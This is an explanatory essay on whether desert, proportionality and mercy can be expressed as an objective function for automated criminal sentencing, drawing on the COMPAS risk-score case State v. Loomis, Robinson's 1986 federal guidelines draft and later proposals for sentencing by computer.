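# Can proportionality, desert and mercy be written as an objective function for automated sentencing?

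## What a sentence must weigh and what an objective function is

Sentencing is the stage of a criminal case at which a court sets the punishment of someone who has pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. A judge usually chooses the kind of punishment (prison, a fine, unpaid work, supervision in the community), its length or amount, and its conditions. In many American states, judges may already see a computer's estimate of the offender's risk of committing another crime before they decide. A program that chose the sentence itself would also need a standard for judging one sentence better than another. In computing, that standard is often an objective function, a rule that gives every possible sentence in a case a number so that the program can choose the sentence with the highest number. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the values judges weigh, especially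 proportionality, desert and mercy, can be written into such a rule.

Judges have limited information when they sentence. Most defendants plead guilty, so there is no trial to learn from. In those cases, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s case note *State v. Loomis*, most of the judge's information comes from the presentence report, an official document on the offender's background. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, adds that the judge has met the defendant at only a handful of hearings and knows even less about what effect any possible sentence would have. The criminal lawyer Elizabeth Tiarks told Freiberger (2024), for *AI be the judge*, that most presentence reports in England and Wales are now short because the courts lack time and money. A machine working from the court file would lack the same information.

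In an invented but ordinary case, a 24-year-old woman with no criminal record drove the car for a robbery. She has pleaded guilty and is the only carer of a small child. In many legal systems, a judge could defend anything from supervision in the community to some years in prison, depending on which purposes of punishment come first.

### The purposes of a sentence

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, lists four purposes of punishment that American law accepts as legitimate. Retribution means punishing offenders because they deserve it for their crimes. Deterrence means discouraging crime through fear of punishment. Incapacitation means stopping offenders from committing more crimes, usually by locking them up. Rehabilitation means changing offenders so that they no longer want or need to commit crimes.

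Philosophers often add condemnation to the definition of punishment. A parking ticket costs money and may deter bad parking, but it need not express society's disapproval, as a criminal sentence does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, revised March 2026) treats this disapproval as part of what makes something a punishment. The penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch makes the same point in *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing* by comparing a tax with a fine, since both take money but only a fine expresses blame toward the person who pays it.

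These purposes can answer different questions. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated the question of why a state should have punishment at all from the questions of whom it may punish and how much. Someone can hold that punishment exists to reduce crime and still think that desert should settle the amount. An objective function for sentencing concerns the amount and kind of punishment.

The main American federal statute on the matter, 18 U.S.C. 3553(a), stands in the U.S. Code (2020) under the title *Imposition of a sentence*. Under it the judge must consider the need for a sentence:

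- to reflect the seriousness of the offence, promote respect for the law and provide just punishment;
- to deter crime;
- to protect the public from further crimes of the defendant;
- to provide the defendant with training, medical care or other treatment.

The judge must also consider the circumstances of the offence, the defendant's history and characteristics, the range in the federal sentencing guidelines (official recommendations for each kind of case), restitution to victims, and the need to avoid unwarranted disparities between similar defendants. The section does not rank the four purposes or assign them weights. Its one general instruction is that the sentence be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to comply with those purposes.

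English law leaves the same gap. It lists five purposes of sentencing in statute, and Freiberger reports that judges decide their relative importance. She recounts a case that Tiarks used in a 2021 paper, in which an offender seriously injured someone with a hammer. The Crown Court imposed a three-year community order with mental health treatment and supervision. The Court of Appeal replaced it with five years in prison. The courts disagreed about what the sentence should achieve, and this led them to different views of what was proportionate.

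Lawyers can distinguish the purposes of sentencing. SCOTUSblog's *Esteras v. United States* reports that in June 2025 the US Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that a judge deciding whether to revoke supervised release (a period of supervision after prison) may not consider retribution for the original crime. The judge must still consider deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation, which Justice Amy Coney Barrett called "forward-looking ends" in a passage quoted in Law360's *Top Court Limits Sentencing Factors For Release Violations*. At the original sentencing, however, all the purposes apply at once, and Donohue remarks that they only occasionally support the same sentence, which complicates any attempt a designer might make to treat each as a separate term in a calculation.

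The purposes of sentencing do not all support the same sentence for the getaway driver. Retribution justifies a real penalty, since robbery is a serious crime and she helped commit it. Deterrence may justify a stiff one if other would-be drivers are likely to hear of it. Her clean record gives little ground for incapacitation, and prison may do her prospects more harm than good.

### Desert, proportionality and mercy

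Desert is the punishment an offender merits for the wrong done, whatever good or harm punishing would bring. It depends on the seriousness of the crime, which von Hirsch divides into the harm the conduct did or risked and the offender's culpability. The driver took part in the same robbery as the people who went inside, but a judge might well find her less culpable. Many desert theorists would also give her some credit for her clean record. Von Hirsch defends a limited discount for first offenders, arguing that a single lapse after years of restraint deserves some sympathy.

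Proportionality is the principle that the severity of a punishment should match the seriousness of the crime. Ordinal proportionality requires that worse crimes get heavier punishments and equally serious crimes get equal ones. Cardinal proportionality concerns how much punishment a given crime deserves in absolute terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* uses two absurd penal codes to show that ordinal proportionality is not enough. One punishes every crime with a fine between $1 and $100, and the other with 40 to 60 years in prison. Both could rank crimes perfectly by seriousness, but the first would fine a murderer only $100 and the second would imprison a litterer for 40 years.

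The absolute amount of punishment a crime deserves is much harder to determine than its rank among other crimes. Von Hirsch says an armed robber plainly deserves substantial punishment, but concedes that nobody can see whether this means two years, three, or some other period. Limiting retributivists conclude that desert sets only an upper and a lower limit, and that the sentence between them should depend on other aims. Von Hirsch objects that two people who did equally bad things could then get quite different sentences. If offenders A and B commit crimes of about the same gravity, and B gets a longer sentence because he seems likelier to reoffend, the court has treated B as more to blame than A, since punishment expresses blame, though he is not. Von Hirsch would instead let each legal system choose the overall level of its penalties, within reason, and then hold it strictly to the ordinal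 ranking.

That answer suits a machine fairly well because it turns the hardest part of desert into a setting that a legislature could choose. But it is one theory among several. Berman (2020) argues that philosophers agree on proportionality only superficially. They differ over what makes an offence serious, whether a sentence can be disproportionately lenient as well as harsh, and whether the principle yields absolute judgements or only comparative ones. A programmer told to "maximise proportionality" would have to take a position on each of these questions.

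Mercy is leniency towards an offender out of concern for her situation. The encyclopedia defines it more narrowly as giving a wrongdoer less than she deserves, out of compassion, though philosophers divide mercy into kinds and count some of them as part of justice. Mercy makes an exception for one person, so it differs from parsimony, the principle of keeping punishment in general as low as its purposes allow.

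The driver's child is the obvious ground for mercy in her case. *Legal Punishment* lists the burdens on an offender's family among the harms that anyone who justifies punishment by its results must count. The same fact can therefore count twice, as a reason for compassion towards the mother and as a harm to a child who did nothing wrong. A judge can notice the overlap and allow for it, but whoever writes a formula has to anticipate it.

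### The objective function

Write *c* for a case, meaning everything the court knows about the offence and the offender, and *s* for a sentence that the law permits in that case. An objective function V gives each such sentence a number, V(s, c). The machine's task is then:

for case c, choose the sentence s that maximises V(s, c).

The formula is trivial, and all the difficulty lies in defining V. A simple version of V scores each sentence separately for its fit with desert, its value in preventing crime, and the room it leaves for mercy, then adds the scores. With invented numbers, three possible sentences for the driver might score as follows.

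| Sentence | Desert | Prevention | Mercy | Total | Total with mercy doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years in prison | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| One year in prison | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Two years' supervision | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 20 |

On the unweighted total, the machine sends her to prison for a year, but if mercy counts double, she goes home. The last two columns use the same facts about the robbery and differ only in the weight given to mercy, which section 3553(a) does not supply.

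V could take forms other than a sum. Some retributivists hold that desert is a positive reason to punish, so a sentence can be too lenient as well as too severe. The desert score would then be highest at the deserved amount and fall on either side. Others treat desert only as a ceiling, so V would rule out every sentence above the deserved maximum and leave the choice among the rest to other aims. The American phrase "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" suggests a third form, in which the machine discards every sentence that fails any of the purposes and takes the least severe of those that remain. This version needs no weights, but it needs a threshold of sufficiency for each purpose, which the statute does not provide either. It also leaves no sentence to choose if the shortest one that would deter is longer than the longest one deserved.

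Ordinal proportionality is a relation between cases, but V scores one case at a time. The designer therefore has to either place all crimes on a common scale of seriousness or require, across all cases, that the sentence chosen for crime *a* be heavier than the one for crime *b* whenever *a* is worse. Mercy can conflict with ordinal proportionality. A second driver who played the same part in the same robbery but has no child would get no extra score for mercy, and might go to prison while the first did not. On von Hirsch's reasoning about A and B, the second driver could complain that the court had blamed her more for the same act.

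Debates about automated sentencing often confuse an objective function with three other devices. A written rule, such as "ten years for armed robbery", assigns a sentence directly to a case. It doesn't score the alternatives, and its drafters may never have compared them. A predictive sentencing model is trained on past cases to estimate the sentence a judge would give. If the records showed that armed robbers always got ten years, it would propose ten years for the next one, as Freiberger explains, whether or not ten years was ever right. A risk score estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. It doesn't choose or rank sentences, though a designer could use it as one input to the prevention column above.

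### Risk scores and *State v. Loomis*

Risk scores are the only device of this kind already used in many courtrooms, and the leading case on them shows that they are far from measuring desert. In early 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five counts over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker, Northpointe, keeps its method secret. COMPAS uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to rate, from one to ten, the risks of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, and Loomis scored high on all three.

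The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The trial judge nonetheless cited "the risk assessment tools", along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

He appealed, arguing that he could not check the secret formula behind his score, that the score described a group and not him, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld the sentence, which the trial judge had said would have been exactly the same without the scores. The justices ruled that courts may use such scores to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to judge whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of that supervision.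 Courts may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The justices reasoned that COMPAS estimates treatment needs and the risk of reoffending, while a sentence also has other purposes, such as retribution, so using the tool to set a sentence's length is "a poor fit".

Two details in the opinion show this. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. Youth therefore raises the score, though many courts treat it as a reason to blame an offender less. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also accepted the use of sex in COMPAS because men reoffend at higher rates on average, so including it makes the predictions more accurate. That is a sound reason to use sex in a prediction,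 but it would be absurd to use it in judging desert, because a man and a woman who drive the same getaway car in the same state of mind have done the same wrong.

The accuracy of COMPAS is in dispute. The justices cited a New York study that found it satisfactory and an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, that found black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to get a wrongly high score. Northpointe disputes that analysis. Better data could settle the disagreement, but the score still would not measure desert. Even a perfect forecast that the driver will never offend again would not determine what she deserves for the robbery she helped commit.

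Judges may still slide from one to the other. Donohue fears "philosophy anchoring", in which a precise-looking risk figure leads the judge to favour incapacitation over the other purposes of sentencing. The Wisconsin justices required written warnings in every report that contains a COMPAS score, but the case note *State v. Loomis* doubts that these will help, since they do not specify how far judges should discount the score. Both arguments rest largely on general research into how people treat figures and expert advice, so they do more to show that the danger is plausible than to measure it.

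### Four questions about the function

People who argue about automated sentencing are often answering different questions. One is whether a function like V exists, which requires that the possible sentences in each case have an order from better to worse that is regular enough for numbers to represent. If desert and mercy share no common scale, there may be no such order, even for a perfectly wise judge.

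The function V might exist even if nobody can write it down. People speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar of their language, and judges might weigh cases consistently without being able to say how. Freiberger reports that Maths for Justice, a study group of lawyers and mathematicians, looked for a way to translate fairness into something an algorithm could use and found none ready. Proportionality and consistency have no clear legal definitions, and the same fact can count for or against an offender. Intoxication, for example, usually makes an offence worse, but it can also reduce the offender's responsibility. The group recommended further work from several angles. Its result is evidence that V is hard to write down, but only weak evidence that V does not exist.

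A program might instead learn the function from data, including parts of it that nobody can state. But records of past sentences show what judges did, which may not be what they should have done. Tiarks asks why anyone who thinks judges' decisions are flawed would train a machine on them. The hammer case adds a smaller problem, because the decisions of the two courts would give the program two very different sentences for one crime.

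The remaining question is whether a machine may be allowed to apply the function, and success on the other three would not settle it. Section 3553(c) requires the court to state in open court its reasons for the particular sentence, and if part of the point of a sentence is to condemn, it may matter who condemns. Few people may care about this in minor matters. Tiarks and her fellow participant Michał Kubiak say AI could be useful for parking offences, where the penalty is already nearly automatic. In the getaway driver's case, someone could believe that a right answer exists and that a program has found it, and still hold that a judge should decide the sentence and tell her.

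## The case for calculating the deserved sentence by formula

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham treated the amount of punishment as something to calculate. He regarded all punishment as an evil, which a state may inflict only to prevent a greater one, and he laid down thirteen rules for proportioning it to the offence. The penalty must outweigh what the offender stood to gain, and it must rise as the chance of punishment falls. If the courts punish only one thief in four, the penalty for stealing £100 must be worse for the thief than losing £400. A greater offence must carry a heavier penalty than a lesser one, so that someone tempted by both has a reason to choose the lesser. Each further harm should add to the penalty, so that an offender who has done some damage still has a reason to stop. The total should never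 exceed what these aims require.

Bentham's quantities measure deterrence, which can call for a different sentence than desert does. Under his rules, a fraud that is hard to detect gets a heavier penalty than an equally wicked one that the police always notice. But a legislature could adapt his method to desert by listing the facts that make an offender deserve more or less punishment, giving each a value, and publishing the rule for combining them.

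The main attraction of calculating sentences by formula is equal treatment. The law professor Paul Robinson served on the US Sentencing Commission, which Congress created in 1984 to write guidelines for federal judges. In his *Dissenting View of Commissioner Paul H. Robinson* (1987), he counted 1,042 federal judges and magistrates passing sentence in more than 102,000 cases a year. He quoted Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that one judge sentences to rehabilitate, another to deter, a third to incapacitate and a fourth simply to punish. A formula gives the same sentence for the same facts, whoever the judge is. The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines, in a passage reproduced by Justia, that giving every offender five years would be uniform but would destroy proportionality. A formula with enough terms could provide both uniformity and proportionality, because it could give a getaway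 driver a different sentence from a gunman and still give two getaway drivers the same one.

A formula would also give the offender reasons she could check. If the driver learns that the gun added eight months to her sentence, she can object that she knew nothing about it, or that eight months is too much for a gun nobody fired. An appeal court could check the reasons too. Robinson thought appeal judges could not review sentences consistently without a stated policy to measure them against. He pointed to Canada, where an official report had found that some sixty years of sentencing appeals had produced principles too general to limit what trial judges did.

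Section 3553(a) also leaves each judge to decide how much weight to give deterrence relative to desert. Written weights would move that decision to people accountable, at least indirectly, to voters. Congress did this in part with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which passed the Senate 91 to 1 and the House 316 to 91. Congress had an independent commission draft the sentencing guidelines and kept the power to reject them.

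### The draft of July 1986

The Commission spent several months trying to turn Robinson's approach into workable guidelines, and he produced a draft dated 10 July 1986. His article *Sentencing System for the 21st Century?* (1987) describes the general design. The court first assigns the offence a value based on the seriousness of the conduct and its consequences. It then adjusts that value for other facts about the offence and the offender, such as a less culpable state of mind, to reach a total in sanction units. Finally, it converts the units into a sentence, choosing both the amount and the method of punishment.

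This last step could leave some room for mercy, because the units measure how much punishment someone has earned before anyone decides its form. If two drivers had equal totals, the court could send the childless one to prison and put the mother under supervision at home, while still blaming them equally. But this would require an exchange rate between months in prison and months under supervision that the childless driver accepts as fair.

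Peter Hoffman, who worked on the Commission's staff at the time, recalls the reasoning behind the draft in *Simplifying the U.S. Sentencing Commission's Offense Scale* (2000). The draft's supporters argued on retributive grounds that "every harm must count", so each harm the defendant caused should add its own punishment to the sentence. Bentham had wanted something similar so that offenders would always have a reason to stop, but the draft's supporters thought that leaving out a harm would leave a wrong unpunished. The draft had 360 offence levels, the numbers that represent a crime's seriousness, so that small harms could add small increments.

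In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Preliminary Observations of the Commission on Commissioner Robinson's Dissent* (1987), Robinson's colleagues complained about the mathematics in his draft, citing formulae "involving multiplication of quartic roots". A quartic root is a fourth root. The fourth root of 16 is 2, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, and the fourth root of 10,000 is 10, so taking roots shrinks large quantities far more than small ones. A designer could use them to stop one enormous financial loss from outweighing everything else in a case, though the commissioners did not explain what the roots were for in Robinson's draft.

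Two of those commissioners, Ilene Nagel and Michael Block, led the research committee and added their own statement. They wrote that when an offender risked a harm but did not cause it, the draft required the judge to estimate the degree of risk and take a corresponding percentage of the value assigned to that harm. The draft also put precise numbers on matters of degree such as provocation and co-operation. The table below applies this kind of calculation to the getaway driver, using invented values. The two judges differ on a single point.

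| Step | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken | 20 | 20 |
| Threat to the shop assistant | 30 | 30 |
| Risk of serious injury (full value 100) | 10% = 10 | 40% = 40 |
| Value of the offence | 60 | 90 |
| Halved for her lesser role | 30 | 45 |
| Cut by a fifth for co-operation | 24 | 36 |
| Sentence at one month per unit | 24 months | 36 months |

Two judges apply the formula correctly to the same robbery, but the sentences they reach differ by a year, only because they disagree about how likely it was that somebody would get hurt.

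### The reaction

Hoffman says the Commission showed the draft informally to a selected group of judges and academics, while the commissioners say they circulated it widely. Both accounts agree that the response was bad. The commissioners' reply, dated 1 May 1987, quotes letters from three judges who all supported sentencing reform. Jon Newman, who had long argued for guidelines, predicted "a generation of needless litigation" and so much confusion that judges would clamour for the old system. Harold Tyler, who had directed the Ford administration's work on reform legislation, called the draft's many gradations "overly refined" and doubted that Congress would accept them. Marvin Frankel, whose studies of disparity had helped start the guideline movement, thought the draft "too far ahead of the times" for the legislators and judges who would consider it.

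The commissioners chose these extracts to support their case, and the objections in them are mostly practical and political. Frankel's is close to praise. None of the three, as quoted, argues that desert cannot be expressed as a number. The commissioners themselves were blunter and called the draft "a kind of academic fantasy".

Their most interesting objection is that the formula would have defeated its purpose. People who wanted less disparity feared that a system that required so many findings would lead judges to different results in similar cases. Nagel and Block said that the Commission's experience with the draft confirmed this. They added that appeal courts would have trouble correcting the differences, because each would rest on a trial judge's view of the facts. They gave no figures, but the table above shows how it could happen. A formula removes the judge's discretion over the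 weights, but the judge keeps some discretion in choosing what to enter.

Other critics, who cared most about crime control, expected long hearings and appeals, with fewer offenders getting the punishment they should. Still others thought judges would have almost no room to respond to unusual cases.

A later draft kept much of the detail and met similar complaints in October at the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Hearing* (1986) in New York. One witness, Owen Walker, found it too complicated and said that the Commission had dealt well with aggravating factors but had done nothing about mitigating ones. Another, Phyllis Bamberger, thought the values given to aggravating factors seemed arbitrary. Simplifying the draft would not answer her complaint, because cutting some arbitrary values does not justify the ones that remain.

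### Robinson's answer

The guidelines the Commission adopted in April 1987 used a table of 43 offence levels. Robinson was the only voting member to dissent, and he had also dissented from an earlier version in *Dissenting View of Commissioner Paul H. Robinson to the Proposed Sentencing Guidelines* (1987). He mainly objected that his colleagues had kept the numbers but not the reasons for them. They had started from the average of past sentences, and Robinson argued that an average of rational sentences can be irrational.

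He gave the example of a young addict who sells drugs to acquaintances to pay for his own habit. One judge gives him a long prison term to deter other sellers. Another gives him a very short one followed by supervised treatment, expecting that a cured addict will stop dealing. Each sentence makes sense given its aim, but the average of the two is too short to deter other sellers and includes no treatment.

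Robinson also listed what he called "free" harms, which added nothing to the guideline sentence. A burglar who beat the homeowner got the same guideline range as one who did not, because the burglary guideline left out physical injury. Firing a gun added five levels in a serious assault but two in a kidnapping, and having one added two in a burglary. Some drug trafficking started at the same level as a breach of the Wild Free-Roaming Horses and Burros Act. He argued that without a stated theory, nobody could tell whether such results were mistakes.

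The other commissioners had answers to much of this. They said the drug offence in the last comparison might be the possession of three marijuana plants, and they saw nothing odd in ranking that with a threat to wild horses. They had also done more than copy averages. They used 10,000 case reports to estimate how much time offenders had served for different combinations of facts, then changed the results that seemed unreasonable. For instance, robbers of individuals had served considerably less time than bank robbers in otherwise similar cases. The commissioners could find no rationale for the difference, so they treated the two crimes alike.

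The guidelines left out factors that seldom arose. Of 1,110 robberies in the data, 40 involved physical injury and 3 a death, so the robbery guideline included injury but not death. If someone died, the judge could depart from the guidelines by sentencing outside the recommended range, or the prosecutor could bring a separate charge. Leaving out rare factors is a sensible way to keep a rulebook short. But rarity is a weaker reason for omitting injury from the burglary guideline, since Robinson considered injury in a burglary commonplace and the federal parole guidelines already took account of it.

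Nagel and Block defended the lack of a theory by arguing that scholars had failed for centuries to agree on a single rationale for punishment, and that Congress had told the Commission to serve several purposes at once. That is true, but Robinson had asked only for a governing policy that told judges how to pursue those purposes together. A commission that declines to adopt such a policy still has to assign a number to every offence. When the commissioners decided to treat bank robbers and street robbers equally, they made a judgement about desert, or perhaps deterrence, and a reader cannot tell which.

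Robinson argued that a complete system need not be complicated. A drafter could set the value of an injury or a weapon once and apply it to every crime, and could replace the overlapping offences in federal law with broad categories such as arson and theft. The commissioners objected that Congress had considered such a reform of the criminal code for more than a decade without enacting it, and that they had no mandate to do it themselves. This is awkward for the argument from democratic control, because Robinson's simpler formula depended on changes to the definitions of crimes that elected legislators had not been willing to pass.

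Both sides also claimed that the other's system would increase disparity. Robinson cited trials of an earlier draft whose looser rules also allowed disagreement: California probation officers scoring cases under it reached markedly different sentencing ranges. He warned that the final guidelines might produce more disparity than before, but in *One Perspective on Sentencing Reform* he later concluded that disparity had fallen significantly and that nobody had addressed the problem of irrational sentences.

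### A formula for a computer to run

Thirty years later, two Australian legal scholars took up the idea. In *Sentencing by Computer*, Bagaric and Wolf (2018) argue that a well-designed program could set sentences more fairly and effectively than judges do. Some of the old objections no longer hold, because a computer can easily multiply quartic roots and can use a scale of 360 levels as easily as one of 43.

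One argument for calculating sentences by formula is that sentencing suits a computer. Its aims are often well established. Where the law already prescribes penalties, a lawyer can often work out the right one mathematically, at least to within a reasonable range. The court has also settled the facts by the time of sentencing, so nobody needs human judgement to decide whether a witness is telling the truth.

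The last of these reasons is the weakest. A guilty plea establishes that the driver took part in the robbery, but not how great a risk of injury she helped create or how far the others pressured her into it. Those are the findings on which the two judges in the table could differ. A computer would remove arithmetic errors from Robinson's scheme, but judges could still disagree about these findings.

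Bagaric and Wolf want the program to include every relevant variable and weight each aim and consideration appropriately. Penalties should be proportionate and reflect evidence about what punishment can achieve. The program should leave out considerations that discriminate, directly or indirectly, against particular groups. The weight given to previous convictions alone can more than double a sentence. Under the federal guidelines, a crime at level 15 carries 18 to 24 months for a first offender and 41 to 51 months for someone in the category for the longest records. In earlier work, Bagaric argued that previous convictions should count for less. A legislator who disagreed could at least find the weight in the program and propose another.

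They first conclude that, under the law as it stands, a computer would make sentences more consistent and predictable and would reduce disproportionately harsh ones. They then consider a reformed law, and suggest that moving to computers might itself lead to reform, since American legislatures also rethought the purpose of sentencing when they moved from open discretion to fixed penalties.

Sentencing grids, which set penalties by the crime and the offender's record, are a discouraging precedent. Bagaric and Wolf themselves name them as a key cause of mass incarceration in the United States, where the imprisonment rate is more than five times the average in other developed countries. They blame the severe penalties that politicians chose, and observe that criminals have no political capital. But the same politicians would presumably have a say in the weights of a sentencing program. Explicit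 weights make harshness easier to see and repeal, but they also make it easy to enact, since a legislature could add a year to every robbery sentence by changing one figure.

Bagaric and Wolf admit other difficulties. Programmers may miss nuances that experienced judges know, which would make sentences too harsh or too lenient. Risk scores fed into the calculation could carry over existing discrimination against African American and poor offenders. The results can also be no better than the data and the algorithm behind them. Bagaric and Wolf believe that careful design can overcome all of these problems. They have a fair point about discrimination, because a judge's prejudice can't be deleted the way a variable in a formula can. Nuance is harder to handle because someone has to put it into words before it can be programmed.

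### Adding up harms

Robinson's draft and Bagaric and Wolf's program both weight each consideration separately and combine the weights into one result. Nagel and Block cited three studies, published in 1978 and 1980, against this way of measuring seriousness. According to their summary, nobody can derive the seriousness of an offence by adding up its component harms, and two or three offences are not two or three times as serious as one. Such research scales the gravity of crimes from people's ratings, so it measures how people judge, and a retributivist could reply that people judge badly. A formula can also do something other than add, as Robinson's evidently did if it multiplied roots.

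The sentence then depends on which mathematical operation the formula uses. Robinson complained that the guidelines counted only the total loss, and so treated a man who defrauded two widows of $100,000 each the same as one who defrauded forty widows of $5,000 each. Nagel and Block replied by asking which man should get the longer sentence, and by how much, a question to which three simple formulae give three different answers.

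| How the formula combines the losses | Two widows | Forty widows |
|---|---|---|
| Add the losses | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Take the fourth root of each loss, then add | 36 | 336 |
| Square each loss, then add | 20 billion | 1 billion |

Adding the losses makes the two frauds equally serious. Taking roots of the losses first makes the number of victims matter most, so the fraud on forty widows comes out more than nine times as serious as the fraud on two. Squaring them first suits someone who thinks ruining a person is far worse than taking a sum she can spare, and it makes the fraud on two widows twenty times as serious. The drafter cannot choose among these methods by arithmetic and must already know what makes fraud wrong, which is what Robinson meant by asking for a theory.

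Harms can also overlap. Robinson described two members of the Ku Klux Klan who try to murder a black family by burning down their $100,000 house at night, though the family escapes. The guidelines counted only the most serious aggravating factor, the risk of death, and ignored the destruction of a home, the violation of civil rights and the property damage. He was right that this leaves out a great deal, but if every item on his list counts in full, the formula counts the house twice, once as a home and once as property.

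Robinson thought a factor should count the same in every offense, which is why it bothered him that the amount a gunshot added to a sentence varied. The commissioners pointed out that a knife has a different significance in a car theft, where the thief rarely meets the owner, than in a robbery, where the confrontation is intended. Nagel and Block reported that the insistence on fixed values made his system almost impossible to modify without unwanted results elsewhere. A drafter can instead let the value of each factor depend on the others. Twenty factors make 190 pairs, and the drafter must choose a number for each pair that matters and be able to justify it publicly.

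## The case for learning proportionate sentences from past ones

A program could also derive its numbers from past sentences, so that no drafter has to choose and defend a value for every factor. In *Predicting Proportionality*, the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao (2018) proposes an algorithm that does not define proportionality. Unlike COMPAS, which forecasts offenders' behavior, it would only predict what sentence a judge in the same jurisdiction would consider proportionate in the case at hand.

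In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Jesper Ryberg describes how the proposal would work. The courts record the sentences in a large number of decided cases, along with the facts that bore on each sentence. A judge with a new case enters the same kinds of facts, and the algorithm returns the sentence expected from past practice. The judge may depart from it and must give reasons for the sentence. The decision is then added to the dataset.

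In the getaway driver's case, the judge would enter the robbery, the gun, her minor role, her guilty plea, her clean record and her child, and the algorithm might return 18 months. Nobody would have to specify how many months the gun should add. The judge should ignore the figure when a rare event makes an otherwise reliable prediction unreliable, which psychologists call a "broken leg" case. For example, someone who goes to the cinema every Friday will probably go this Friday, unless he has just broken his leg.

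Chiao expects sentences in similar cases to cluster more closely around their average once judges can see what their colleagues do. Sentences can differ widely now. Ryberg cites a four-year Nebraska study in which one judge gave drug offenders prison terms twice as long as a colleague did in similar cases. One cause may be that judges see different cases. In *Punishing on a Curve*, Leibovitch (2017) argues that judges rank an offender's blameworthiness relative to the other cases before them. Where separate courts handle minor and serious crimes, the courts for minor crimes sometimes give heavier sentences for similar conduct. A model that pools cases from every court would give each judge more cases to compare.

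The narrowing depends on judges heeding the predictions. Chiao notes that earlier attempts in Canada to supply judges with sentencing information failed because judges were indifferent to it, and an advisory prediction is just as easy to ignore.

### Prediction without a theory of punishment

Bagaric and Wolf would give aggravating and mitigating factors fixed weights in their program. Chiao objects that this treats a sentence as the sum of those factors. Moral particularists, who doubt that general principles settle what is right in each case, usually hold that the same fact can count in opposite directions in different cases. For example, being a carer is a reason for leniency towards a getaway driver, but a reason for a harsher sentence for someone who robs the person in her care.

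Predicting sentences requires only a correlation between the facts of cases and the sentences judges impose. Chiao thinks it would be surprising, and rather disturbing, if there were none. A flexible model can let a fact shorten sentences when it appears with some facts and lengthen them when it appears with others, provided that the records contain enough cases of both kinds. Judges could therefore be predictable even if neither they nor anyone else could state a principle behind their decisions. But particularism does not guarantee that they are. Particularists accept that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way too, but Chiao points out that this does not imply any general pattern, so whether one exists has to be checked in the data.

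Chiao makes a similar argument about the purposes of punishment. Canadian law lists several, and a formula would have to rank or weight them. A predictive model doesn't have to, because the judges in the records have already weighed the purposes, each in their own way, and the model can be trained on the resulting sentences alone. But the judges' disagreement remains in the data. If some sentenced to deter and others to rehabilitate, the program has to reduce both kinds of sentence to a single prediction, which depends on what the program optimises.

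### What the model optimises

Training adjusts the model until its predictions are as close as possible to the recorded sentences. If a machine then used the model to choose sentences, V(s, c) would be highest when *s* equals the predicted sentence for case *c*. The score would measure closeness to past practice, and would reflect justice only to the extent that past sentences were just.

"Close" also needs a definition. Suppose ten cases are alike in every recorded fact, but six of the offenders got 12 months and four got 36. One common method is to find the prediction with the smallest sum of squared gaps from the actual sentences. This is the mean, (6 × 12 + 4 × 36) ÷ 10 = 21.6 months, which no judge chose. Another common method is to add up the gaps without squaring them, which makes the median, 12 months, the best prediction. A designer who thought undue leniency worse than undue severity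 could change this second method to count each month of shortfall twice, and the best prediction would then be 36 months.

| Prediction | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error, shortfalls doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2,304 | **96** | 192 |
| 21.6 months | **1,382** | 115 | 173 |
| 36 months | 3,456 | 144 | **144** |

Squaring gives large misses much more weight, so it pulls the prediction towards the harsh minority. Absolute error follows the majority, however harsh the minority was. If the four had got 60 months each, the median would still be 12, while the mean would rise to 31.2. The choice of measure can nearly double a prison term, and nothing in the ten cases shows which is right. It is a moral choice about what to do when judges disagree, but a programmer might pick squared error merely because statisticians often use it.

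Using squared error also assumes that a compromise between two sentences is a sensible sentence, which Robinson's example of the young addict puts in doubt. Frej Klem Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, adds that many theories of just sentencing count punishing too much as a worse error than punishing too little, a distinction that neither of the two common measures makes. The program could show the judge all ten sentences and recommend none, but a machine that passes sentence itself must produce one number.

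### Less disparity, but not always more justice

Ryberg accepts for the sake of argument that Chiao's algorithm would bring sentences closer together, and asks whether it would also bring them closer to what offenders deserve. Suppose the algorithm predicts the mean in the ten cases, and that in ten further cases just like them each judge moves halfway towards it. The 12-month sentences become 16.8 months and the 36-month sentences become 28.8, so the gap between them falls from 24 months to 12. The table shows the total distance of the ten sentences from the deserved one, under two views of what the crime deserves.

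| Deserved sentence | Total distance before | Total distance after |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 120 months | 62.4 months |
| 6 months | 156 months | 156 months |

If the crime deserves 24 months, the algorithm has made the sentences much more just. If it deserves six months, the algorithm has removed 28.8 months of excess punishment from four offenders and added the same total to the other six. Ryberg thinks that many real cases resemble the second row, because retributivists generally believe that courts punish too severely. Von Hirsch has argued that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes.

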